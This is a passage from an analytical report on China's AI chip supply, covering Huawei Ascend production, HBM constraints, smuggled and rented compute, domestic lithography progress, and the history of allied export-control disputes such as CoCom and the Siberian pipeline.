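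SMIC also produces more defective chips than TSMC and takes longer to make them. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months on a similar node at TSMC. Huawei has adapted to SMIC's poor yields by using smaller dies. The Ascend 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each.

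Smaller dies improve yield because each is less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. SMIC does not publish its defect rate, so this example assumes 0.3 per square centimetre. The yield is then e^(−2.0), or 14 per cent, for a die of 6.65 square centimetres and e^(−1.2), or 30 per cent, for one of 4 square centimetres. With two dies per accelerator, and ignoring waste at the edge, a standard wafer would give about 7 accelerators with the large dies and about 27 with the small ones. Each accelerator with small dies has 40 per cent less silicon, but the wafer produces more than twice as much working silicon.

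Memory is still the tighter limit in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the US restrictions of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output for the year depends on where each chip's memory comes from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM |
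| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the total still depends on foreign memory, and half uses no HBM. The 950PR has the same processor dies as the 950DT but only 40 per cent of its memory bandwidth, so Huawei sells it for the part of inference that processes the user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 Ascends in the second half of 2026, well above the 572,000 that IDC counted in the first half.

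The chips are several years behind. The 950 is about half as fast on 8-bit numbers as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers. The gap is much narrower in memory bandwidth, where the B300 has twice as much as the 950DT. If the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, both provide the same bandwidth per dollar. Some press accounts rank the 950PR above the H100, perhaps because they compare its speed on 4-bit numbers with the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers.

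Epoch AI compares total output by converting every chip into "H100-equivalents" based on its arithmetic speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's expected 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei's output is a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and each is on average six to seven times as powerful. McGuire independently estimated 4 per cent for 2026 and expected 2 per cent in 2027.

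Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and uses nearly four times the power of Nvidia's comparable systems. A system that links 8,192 chips is due at the end of 2026. At that size distant chips have to share connections, so performance depends heavily on software that keeps related work close together. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at about 7 per cent of that of the largest American one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's older Ascend chips provide computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

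A rival chip producer can matter without coming close to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei makes between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would mean roughly doubling its output every year. That would be no more than 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but it would be more than half of what Nvidia makes now and might cover a large part of China's needs.

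### Which chips train Chinese models

Chinese developers have mostly trained their models on foreign chips. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that more than 90 per cent of the models they examined from 2017 to 2024 used Western hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

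In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, which it said it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers had reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the release, while Nvidia and AMD got no early access. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services offered V4 within hours, and orders for Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip jumped.

Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but Huawei did not specify which stage. In pre-training, the model learns from trillions of tokens, which are words or word fragments. In post-training, developers refine the model, largely by having it generate answers and scoring them, which is much the same work as inference. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's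 Blackwell chips.

Cunningham checked the four-to-one ratio and found it reasonable for inference, in which a chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. For training, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends. He concludes that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training. No public evidence establishes that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

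V4 thus removes one obstacle for Huawei, the lack of a leading model that runs well on its chips at release. It does little to tie anyone to Huawei's Ascend chips, because DeepSeek published the model in standard formats that also run on Nvidia's. The longer-term benefit could be to Huawei's software, CANN. Nvidia improved its own software, CUDA, over many years by working with demanding customers who found its faults. The scarcity of Nvidia chips now gives Chinese developers a reason to help Huawei improve CANN in the same way, and this part of the argument that export controls backfire has good support. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still judged CANN to be years behind, and Chinese developers still chose Nvidia when they could get it.

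Better evidence on pre-training comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. It says that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without a serious failure. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. The usual estimate of the work needed is six operations per active parameter per token, and LongCat learned from about 35 trillion tokens:

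6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham thinks Meituan probably used Ascend 910B-class chips, because the company said its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's H800. He estimates the final training run took about 33 days and finds the company's account technically plausible. So Chinese chips can train a very large model. But Meituan's model, LongCat, performs about as well as Google's small, cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and some 910B-class chips may contain foreign parts.

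The strongest Chinese models seem to have been developed on American hardware. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese developers bear traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally import. Cunningham calculates that a run on the scale of Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's new 950DTs and about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. A developer could tolerate 49 days for a single run, but the many experiments before it would cause a longer delay, because they can use four or more times as much computing power as the final run.

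### Rented and smuggled computing power

Sales figures for China leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and may leave out most smuggled chips. IFP estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22 per cent, according to Mint. The Commerce Department has since restricted remote access, so the remote-access share may fall.

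In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up every source it could identify:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Total | about 2,800,000 | |

The true total could be between 1.8 and 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from what Chinese models would need and also reached about 2.8 million, which lends the estimate some support, though both numbers rest on many guesses. The estimate for remote access is especially unstable. By November, ChinaTalk had rebuilt its model and put the share at about a fifth.

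The one-fifth figure understates the importance of the rented chips because they sit in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together. Counting only clusters large enough for such training, ChinaTalk estimates that remotely rented chips make up a third of China's supply, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. It also estimated the total by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the volume each seemed to handle, and got a broadly similar answer.

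According to ChinaTalk's April figures, foreign-designed chips, most of them Nvidia's, provided about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Many Chinese purchase orders now go to Huawei instead of Nvidia, but Chinese developers still use Nvidia's chips in their work.

### What tighter controls would change by 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects the ratio of US computing power to the computing power available to Chinese companies under two US policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. The stricter one enforces the limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratio in 2030 also depends on how well China's own chip production grows.

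| US policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 17 | 5 |

Whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly, the stricter policy leaves the United States further ahead. But according to the argument about rivals, strict controls are what make Chinese production grow quickly. If that were entirely true, the looser policy would come with slow growth and the stricter policy with quick growth, and the American lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 in both cases. The controls would have given the United States a larger lead for a few years, about 12 to 1 in 2027 instead of 7 to 1, but left it with a stronger competitor in 2030.

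US export controls and the growth of Chinese chipmakers are probably not that tightly linked. Beijing was already restricting American chips when Washington was willing to sell them, so Chinese producers would have had a protected market under the looser policy too. How quickly they can grow depends more on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and on SMIC's yields, both of which require chipmaking machines.

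## Chipmaking machines: what China can replace

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market reached 35 per cent in 2025, but it varies widely by type of machine. They sell competitive etching and cleaning tools, while every advanced chip made in a Chinese factory still depends on lithography machines from ASML.

### Shares by type of machine

The table's shares of Chinese purchases are for 2025. Most come from China's semiconductor industry association, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (August 2026). The cleaning figure is an analysts' estimate reported in Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). Georgetown University's CSET calculated the 2024 shares of world sales from companies' reported revenue.

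| Machine | Foreign leaders | Chinese makers | Share of Chinese purchases | Share of world sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC | over 40% | 11% (dry etching) |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | over 40% | 7% |
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | Japanese firms | Naura, ACM Research | about 50% | 35% (dry removal only) |
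| Inspection and measurement | KLA | SiCarrier | 25% | not given |
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE, Aishengna | 18% | close to zero |

The last two columns differ partly because Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home. According to CSIS, they had 3.2 per cent of world sales in 2023 and 9.6 per cent of Chinese purchases, a share three times as large. If the same ratio held for dry etching, 11 per cent of the world market would be about a third of the Chinese market, so a Chinese market share of over 40 per cent a year later is believable.

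Naura's etching tools have moved from older nodes towards the most advanced ones in China. The company put them into 14-nanometre production and by late 2025 was testing them on SMIC's 7-nanometre line, according to Reuters. It also supplies etching tools for memory chips with more than 300 layers. Its revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 was 27 billion yuan, over four times its revenue for all of 2020.

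China's progress in deposition is more uneven. Naura raised its share of the world market for physical vapour deposition, a common way of coating wafers with metal, from 1 to 10 per cent in five years. But Chinese companies had less than 1 per cent of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and is essential for the most advanced chips. A Chinese factory could therefore buy 40 per cent of its deposition tools at home and still need foreign ones to run an advanced line. CSIS thinks the gains in etching and deposition mostly reflect sales for older nodes. Naura reportedly supplies 60 per cent of the furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre line.

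A big reason for China's high world share in dry photoresist removal is that a Beijing investor bought the market leader, the American company Mattson, in 2016. The market is small, at about $300 million a year, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching. Hwatsing's growth in polishing machines, which flatten the wafer between steps, came more from its own development. China's share of that market rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, nearly all of it from Hwatsing.

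The 18 per cent figure for lithography looks too high if it is a share of spending. ASML earned about a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, so Chinese makers would have needed lithography sales of roughly €2 billion to reach that share. In public tenders that year, state-affiliated buyers placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts, worth a total of 850 million yuan (about $120 million), not much more than the price of one ASML immersion machine. Tenders leave out private purchases, but the association may well have counted machines rather than money. Most of the Chinese machines are used for older nodes or packaging.

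All these figures also cover a single year's purchases. Chinese factories bought most of the machines they now use when the domestic share was far lower. New factories will use a larger share of Chinese machines. The memory maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 controls and is moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

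### The rule that half of new equipment be Chinese

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had begun requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The government has not published the rule, but companies that want state approval to build or expand a factory have to show through their procurement tenders that they meet it. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they make exceptions where Chinese tools are scarce and set looser requirements for advanced production lines. One of Reuters' sources said the eventual aim was 100 per cent.

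Reuters does not explain how officials measure the half. If they go by value, and lithography takes a quarter of a factory's equipment budget, the factory can buy all its lithography machines abroad as long as it buys two-thirds of its other equipment, by value, from Chinese companies. Such a rule would affect lithography purchases much less than foreign makers' sales of etching, deposition and cleaning tools, including tools that Washington, Tokyo and The Hague still let them sell.

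Beijing caused those lost sales, though American controls helped create the conditions for its rule. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC hardly gave Chinese toolmakers a chance until US restrictions left it no choice. The rule can explain only part of the 35 per cent share in 2025, because officials began applying it only in the months before Reuters' report. It should have more effect on later figures, and the market is growing. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028.

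Some of the people who stand to gain are less confident than one might expect from these numbers. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean described China's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". They proposed a national effort to secure a fully Chinese 28-nanometre production system and a 7-nanometre trial line.

### Making 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV

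The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a regular pattern is roughly:

width = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The water in the best immersion machines raises it to 1.35. The factor *k* depends on the process, and 0.28 is close to the practical limit. With 193-nanometre light, the narrowest line these machines can print is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nanometres wide. Lines of that width with equal gaps repeat every 80 nanometres.

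The finest wiring on a 7-nanometre-class chip repeats about every 40 nanometres. (Node names such as "7-nanometre" no longer match any dimension on the chip.) A factory with immersion machines can print every second line, trim each to 20 nanometres, and then print the missing lines in between. This technique, called multiple patterning, can require three or four exposures for the densest layers, which an EUV machine can print in one.

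Each extra exposure takes machine time. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour, so a machine can complete a layer that needs four exposures on about 82 wafers an hour. The wafer also has to go back through other tools between exposures.

Yield suffers because each set of lines has to land exactly between the others. Engineers call the alignment error overlay, and on ASML's best immersion machines it is 2.5 nanometres. An error of that size turns two 20-nanometre gaps into one of 17.5 and one of 22.5, which a chip can tolerate. In December 2025 SMEE, a state-backed lithography company in Shanghai, won a government contract for a machine with an overlay of 15 nanometres, meant for much coarser chips. On a 7-nanometre-class layer, that error would leave gaps of 5 and 35 nanometres, and many neighbouring wires would touch.

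More steps also mean more chances of a defect. If each exposure, with the etching and cleaning that follow, ruins 0.5 per cent of the dies, a chip with 20 demanding layers and one exposure per layer has a yield of 0.995²⁰, or 90 per cent. With three exposures per layer, the yield falls to 0.995⁶⁰, or 74 per cent.

Factories can avoid some of the alignment error by coating the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removing the line, which leaves two narrow lines in its place. This method replaces exposures with deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. But the factory still needs a good immersion machine to print the original lines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled, not to Chinese lithography.

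### Chinese lithography machines

| Machine | Maker | Finest chips | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 365 and 248 nm light | SMEE | about 110 nm | In use in factories |
| Dry, 193 nm light | SMEE | 90 nm | Accounts of its sales conflict |
| Immersion, 193 nm light | Aishengna | 28 nm in one exposure, 7 nm with several | First few machines, for testing in factories |
| EUV, 13.5 nm light | State project that Huawei coordinates | none yet | Prototype produces light |

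In November 2026 SMEE showed a new generation of machines and said that more than 90 per cent of their key components were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT describes them as dry machines that use the two longest wavelengths, so the 90 per cent figure does not apply to immersion machines. SMEE also reported that its machines had processed over 10 million wafers in total. One of ASML's fastest immersion machines, running nonstop, would process that many in about three and a half years.

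SMEE's dry 193-nanometre machine was in mass production by May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. But *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published by the AI Futures Project in June 2026, found no commercial sales of the machine. SMEE announced an immersion machine in 2023 and has not deployed it.

A newer company, Yuliangsheng, has made more progress with immersion lithography. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's machine in 2025. The design is comparable to an ASML model from about 2008, and Tom's Hardware wrote at the time that SMIC was more likely trying out first patterns than making chips with it.

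In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started manufacturing immersion machines. Potkin (2026) of Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Aishengna plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. ASML ships roughly 130 immersion machines a year.

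"Mass production" overstates the status of five machines that still need testing. Nobody has published their speed, overlay or yield. Many critical components come from Japan, and late deliveries limited output to five. Export controls on those components could therefore stop production, even though the machines count as Chinese.

The EUV project is much further from production. Engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly at ASML, finished a prototype in early 2025 using parts from older ASML machines. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* reports that it generated EUV light but had produced no working chips. Beijing wants it to produce chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Optics are a major obstacle because only the German company Zeiss can make sufficiently precise mirrors (TechRepublic's *Inside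 China's 'Manhattan Project'*). The light is also too weak, as a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines run at about 600.

Forecasts for immersion machines differ by several years. The bank UBS expects China to manufacture them in volume within two to five years and thinks EUV machines are unlikely within ten. AI Futures Project gives later dates for immersion because it forecasts when Chinese machines will be making 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale. It matched Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to ship a model capable of 7 nanometres, and TSMC began selling such chips three years after that, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China. A second method, based on how long the whole industry took, gives 2032 to 2038. Together, the two methods give 2037 to 2044 for EUV.

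These dates are based on ASML's pace, and China could well move faster. Its engineers know which approaches worked, the state pays for work with no commercial return, and AI can now help with the software and simulation. AI Futures Project calls the effect of AI a large source of uncertainty. China also has a disadvantage, because ASML could draw on suppliers that were already world leaders, while Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of the market even for the photoresists that the better DUV machines use. The July production reports came after the forecast but do not contradict it, because a machine under test is at the stage forecast for these years.

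### How many ASML machines China has

Some accounts put the number of ASML machines in China at about 300 and others at about 1,400. Shen Bo, the head of ASML in China, gave the larger figure in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). It covers all the lithography machines, including dry models, and all the measuring machines that ASML would have installed there by the end of 2023. ASML has sold many more machines to China since then.

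*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) gives the smaller figure, more than 300 DUV machines running in Chinese factories. This is the relevant figure for AI chips because it probably covers only immersion machines, the ones that matter for advanced chips. AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines imported from 2021 to 2024, which fits a total of 300 once earlier and later deliveries are added. The figure of 600 that circulated in 2023 was a mistranslation of the number of DUV machines ASML hoped to build each year for the whole world.

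Chinese companies bought many of the 300 in a hurry. Export rules blocked the best immersion models for all of China but blocked the next tier only for certain companies, so most Chinese buyers could still order next-tier machines. In 2024 about 70 per cent of ASML's immersion sales went to Chinese customers, according to a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report summarised in TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025). CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). So a new ban on sales would take years to slow them.

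### Keeping the machines running

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron station engineers at Chinese factories full time to calibrate machines, swap parts and prevent breakdowns. ASML expected to have more than 1,600 employees in China by the end of 2023, along with 12 warehouses and logistics centres and a repair centre. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, and the replacement normally comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. American toolmakers are no longer allowed to service China's advanced factories. ASML still is, but it faces restrictions on upgrades that would make the machines much better. A bill in Congress would end the servicing too.

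Estimates of what would happen to ASML's machines in China without the company's help range from decline to total failure. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the machines would be inoperable within a year. CNAS expects the fleet to degrade sharply in that time, and IO+ reports that yields would fall within 12 to 18 months. None of these estimates is based on experience. BusinessLIVE's *US calls on Dutch firm to join its chip war with China* (2024) noted that nobody had ever tried to run an advanced ASML machine without the company's help.

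ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could join the chipmakers for higher pay. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts, and Beijing RSLaser makes light sources that might replace Cymer's. Chinese factories have been preparing by keeping older ASML machines running with outside engineers and grey-market parts. They could also strip some machines for parts to repair others.

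American tools provide a partial test of whether a factory can keep running without the maker's support. When Lam Research could no longer service its etching machines at some Chinese factories, Naura developed replacements for the worn chucks that hold the wafer. SMIC has kept making 7-nanometre-class chips for years without American service. So losing the maker's support does not by itself shut a factory within a year.

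Lithography machines are the hardest for China to replace. BusinessLIVE reported in 2024 that there were no known alternatives to their specialised lenses and lasers, and even with a Chinese laser, China would still need the lenses. A factory that loses an etching machine can buy another from Naura, but to replace an immersion lithography machine it would have to wait for Aishengna. If breakdowns and stripping for parts took only a tenth of 300 machines out of use each year, China would lose 30 a year, more than Aishengna plans to build in 2027.

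## Why allies disagree about controls

Unlike their American competitors, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in China's advanced factories. To close such gaps, Washington has to persuade other governments to adopt the same restrictions, or make foreign companies comply without their governments' help.

| Type of control | Who restricts exports | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
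| Unilateral | One country, on its own exports | No comparable product from anyone else |
| Plurilateral | A few countries, usually the main suppliers | Every important supplier in the group, with similar rules starting at about the same time |
| Multilateral | The members of a broad standing forum | A common list, consensus and enforcement by each member |
| Extraterritorial | One country, on goods or companies abroad | Something foreign companies cannot do without, and governments that let them comply |

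A control can belong to more than one type. The foreign direct product rule is unilateral because the US government writes it alone, and extraterritorial because it covers goods made abroad. Most writers call CoCom, the West's Cold War committee on export controls, multilateral, but ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* describes it as plurilateral because it was a group of American allies.

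### A game between two suppliers

Suppose countries A and B are the only suppliers of a chipmaking machine, and each earns 3 from selling it to a target country. If one stops, the other sells more and earns 5. Each values denying the target the machine at 4, but that happens only if both stop selling.

| | B restrains itself | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
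| **A sells** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

B does better by selling whether or not A sells. It gets 5 instead of 4 if A holds back, and 3 instead of nothing if A sells. A faces the same choice, so both sell and get 3, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. Backfill causes this outcome. If B could not take over A's customers, it would earn only 3 by selling after A had stopped, and would rather hold back too.

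A can compensate B for joining. Suppose A values denial at 8, as the United States might, and gives B 2 in return for restraint. Both then end up with 6, which is more than B could earn from backfill. The compensation could be money, aid, or an exemption from another rule.

If B comes to see the target as more dangerous, A may not have to pay. Once B values denial at 6, it would rather join A than backfill. But it would still sell if it expected A to sell, because stopping alone brings it nothing. Shared intelligence can change what B wants, but B also needs evidence that A is keeping its word.

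A can instead threaten a penalty of 2 if B sells. Backfill then brings B only 3, so B prefers restraint. But suppose B's government loses support at home worth 2 if it gives in to a threat. Restraint is then worth only 2 to B, so B defies A and accepts the penalty. A must then either back down or carry out a threat that hurts an ally and probably some of A's own companies.

### Cost, threat and sovereignty

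Export controls usually cost some allies more than others. In the early 1980s the Eastern bloc accounted for 1.7 per cent of American exports but 2 to 6 per cent of the larger European countries' trade, according to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989). China matters far more to today's suppliers. It is one of ASML's main markets and the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). Chinese retaliation could add to the cost of lost sales, and a small country has less to retaliate with than the United States.

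Governments can also disagree about how dangerous the target is. Even when the Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe, the allies often put trade ahead of security. Lind and Mastanduno expect less agreement about China than there was about the Soviet Union. Japan has a territorial dispute with China, but the Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese military threat. South Korea and Taiwan do feel threatened, yet both worry about provoking China or being drawn into a US-China war.

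The third disagreement is over who decides. A government may share Washington's aim and accept the cost but still object when American officials tell its companies what they may sell. The United States was the only CoCom member that required licences for re-exports from other members' territory, and some allies saw this as infringing their sovereignty. A French official told American researchers in the late 1970s, "We want to be able to judge for ourselves." A government whose real objection is the cost can also invoke sovereignty, so its statements alone do not show which matters more to it.

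### CoCom

CoCom began meeting in Paris in January 1950. By 1989 it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It rested on a gentlemen's agreement and had no power to punish anyone. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how it worked.

Members kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods. The first two caused little argument. The industrial list had three grades: goods that members would not sell to communist countries without special permission, goods they could sell up to a fixed quantity, and goods they could sell freely if they monitored how the buyer used them. By one estimate, the number of embargoed items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958.

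To sell an embargoed item, a company asked its government to request an exception, and every member had to agree. In 1977 members refused 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. Nobody blocked any of the 419 American requests. The United States made so many because it led the world in computers, which accounted for most exceptions by value. Members were supposed to answer within 18 days, but American officials often took much longer. Some Europeans suspected them of holding up competitors' sales, although the slow American review process could also explain the delays.

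The low refusal rate understates how much the members disagreed, because governments often kept difficult cases away from the committee. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused, then learned that the Soviets could get similar presses from France and asked CoCom for an exception. According to Wrubel, French companies had exported the presses without seeking approval. Because the French would not admit to the sales, CoCom, which required unanimity, refused the American request.

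Backfill also undermined controls that the United States imposed alone. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the policy the following April, but it was too late, and a French company eventually won the contract.

In CoCom's early years, the United States could afford large side payments. In 1949 it gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in economic aid, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. Washington never carried out the threat, and by 1955 Western Europe's eastern trade was worth more than American aid.

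The committee nevertheless lasted until 1994. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how its members cooperated effectively. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they even agreed to stop granting exceptions, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The members shared an enemy and met regularly, so each could see roughly what the others were doing.

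### The Siberian gas pipeline

In December 1981, Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting leaders of the Solidarity trade union. President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European governments had about five hours' warning, according to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019). The ban threatened a pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe that needed turbines and compressors based on American technology.

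Officials in Washington feared that the Soviet gas pipeline would give Moscow leverage over its customers. They expected Western Europe's imports of Soviet gas to roughly double between 1980 and 1988, to about 30 per cent of the gas used in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The Europeans wanted the gas so that they could depend less on Middle Eastern oil. They also wanted the pipeline orders, which were worth more than £200 million to British companies alone.

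The US State Department tried to arrange a deal in which France would press for tighter limits on credit to the Soviet Union and, in return, the United States would help support the franc and leave existing pipeline contracts alone. The Defense Department and the National Security Council opposed any such deal, and Reagan did not honour it. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American patents and licences (Congressional Research Service, *The Soviet Pipeline Info Pack*, 1982).

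European companies at first moved to comply, so the extraterritorial embargo might have worked if their governments had not intervened. France ordered its companies to ignore it. On 2 August 1982 the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, forbade four companies to obey it. He called the embargo "repugnant in international law" and complained that the Americans were still shipping grain to the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1982). One of the four, John Brown, was in Clydebank, where unemployment was close to 20 per cent.

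Japan also had a grievance. In 1981, at Reagan's request, Japan's prime minister agreed that the manufacturer Komatsu would not complete a sale of pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American competitor, Caterpillar, to sell the same kind of machine.

Washington penalised the companies that delivered, including the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser and the French manufacturer Creusot-Loire. The French industry minister had taken legal responsibility for the Dresser shipment, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The penalties also hurt American firms that did business with these companies, and members of Congress began to consider reversing the sanctions. Reagan lifted them on 13 November.

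In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), Reagan presented the withdrawal of sanctions as the result of an allied agreement to tighten controls on strategic goods, coordinate export credit and sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives. The British and French foreign ministers denied that the withdrawal was part of any negotiation. Reagan's letter to Margaret Thatcher the day before, released by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1982), partly supports their denial. In it, he mentioned the agreement but called the decision on sanctions "separate". European companies signed Soviet contracts worth $1.5 billion over the next six months.

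The Atlantic alliance survived the June decision, although the French foreign minister had said the decision could mark the beginning of the alliance's end. CoCom also kept working. The lasting damage was commercial, as European buyers became wary of American suppliers that a future embargo might cut off.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The next big dispute concerned a rule that every member accepted. The Soviet navy had learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track its submarines by their propeller noise. In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation ordered four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, to make quieter propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that guided them. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, but the export papers described simpler two-axis models for a civilian plant in Leningrad.

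Toshiba Machine had earlier turned the Soviets down, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. The company behaved much like supplier B in the game, since restraint seemed pointless once someone else was selling.

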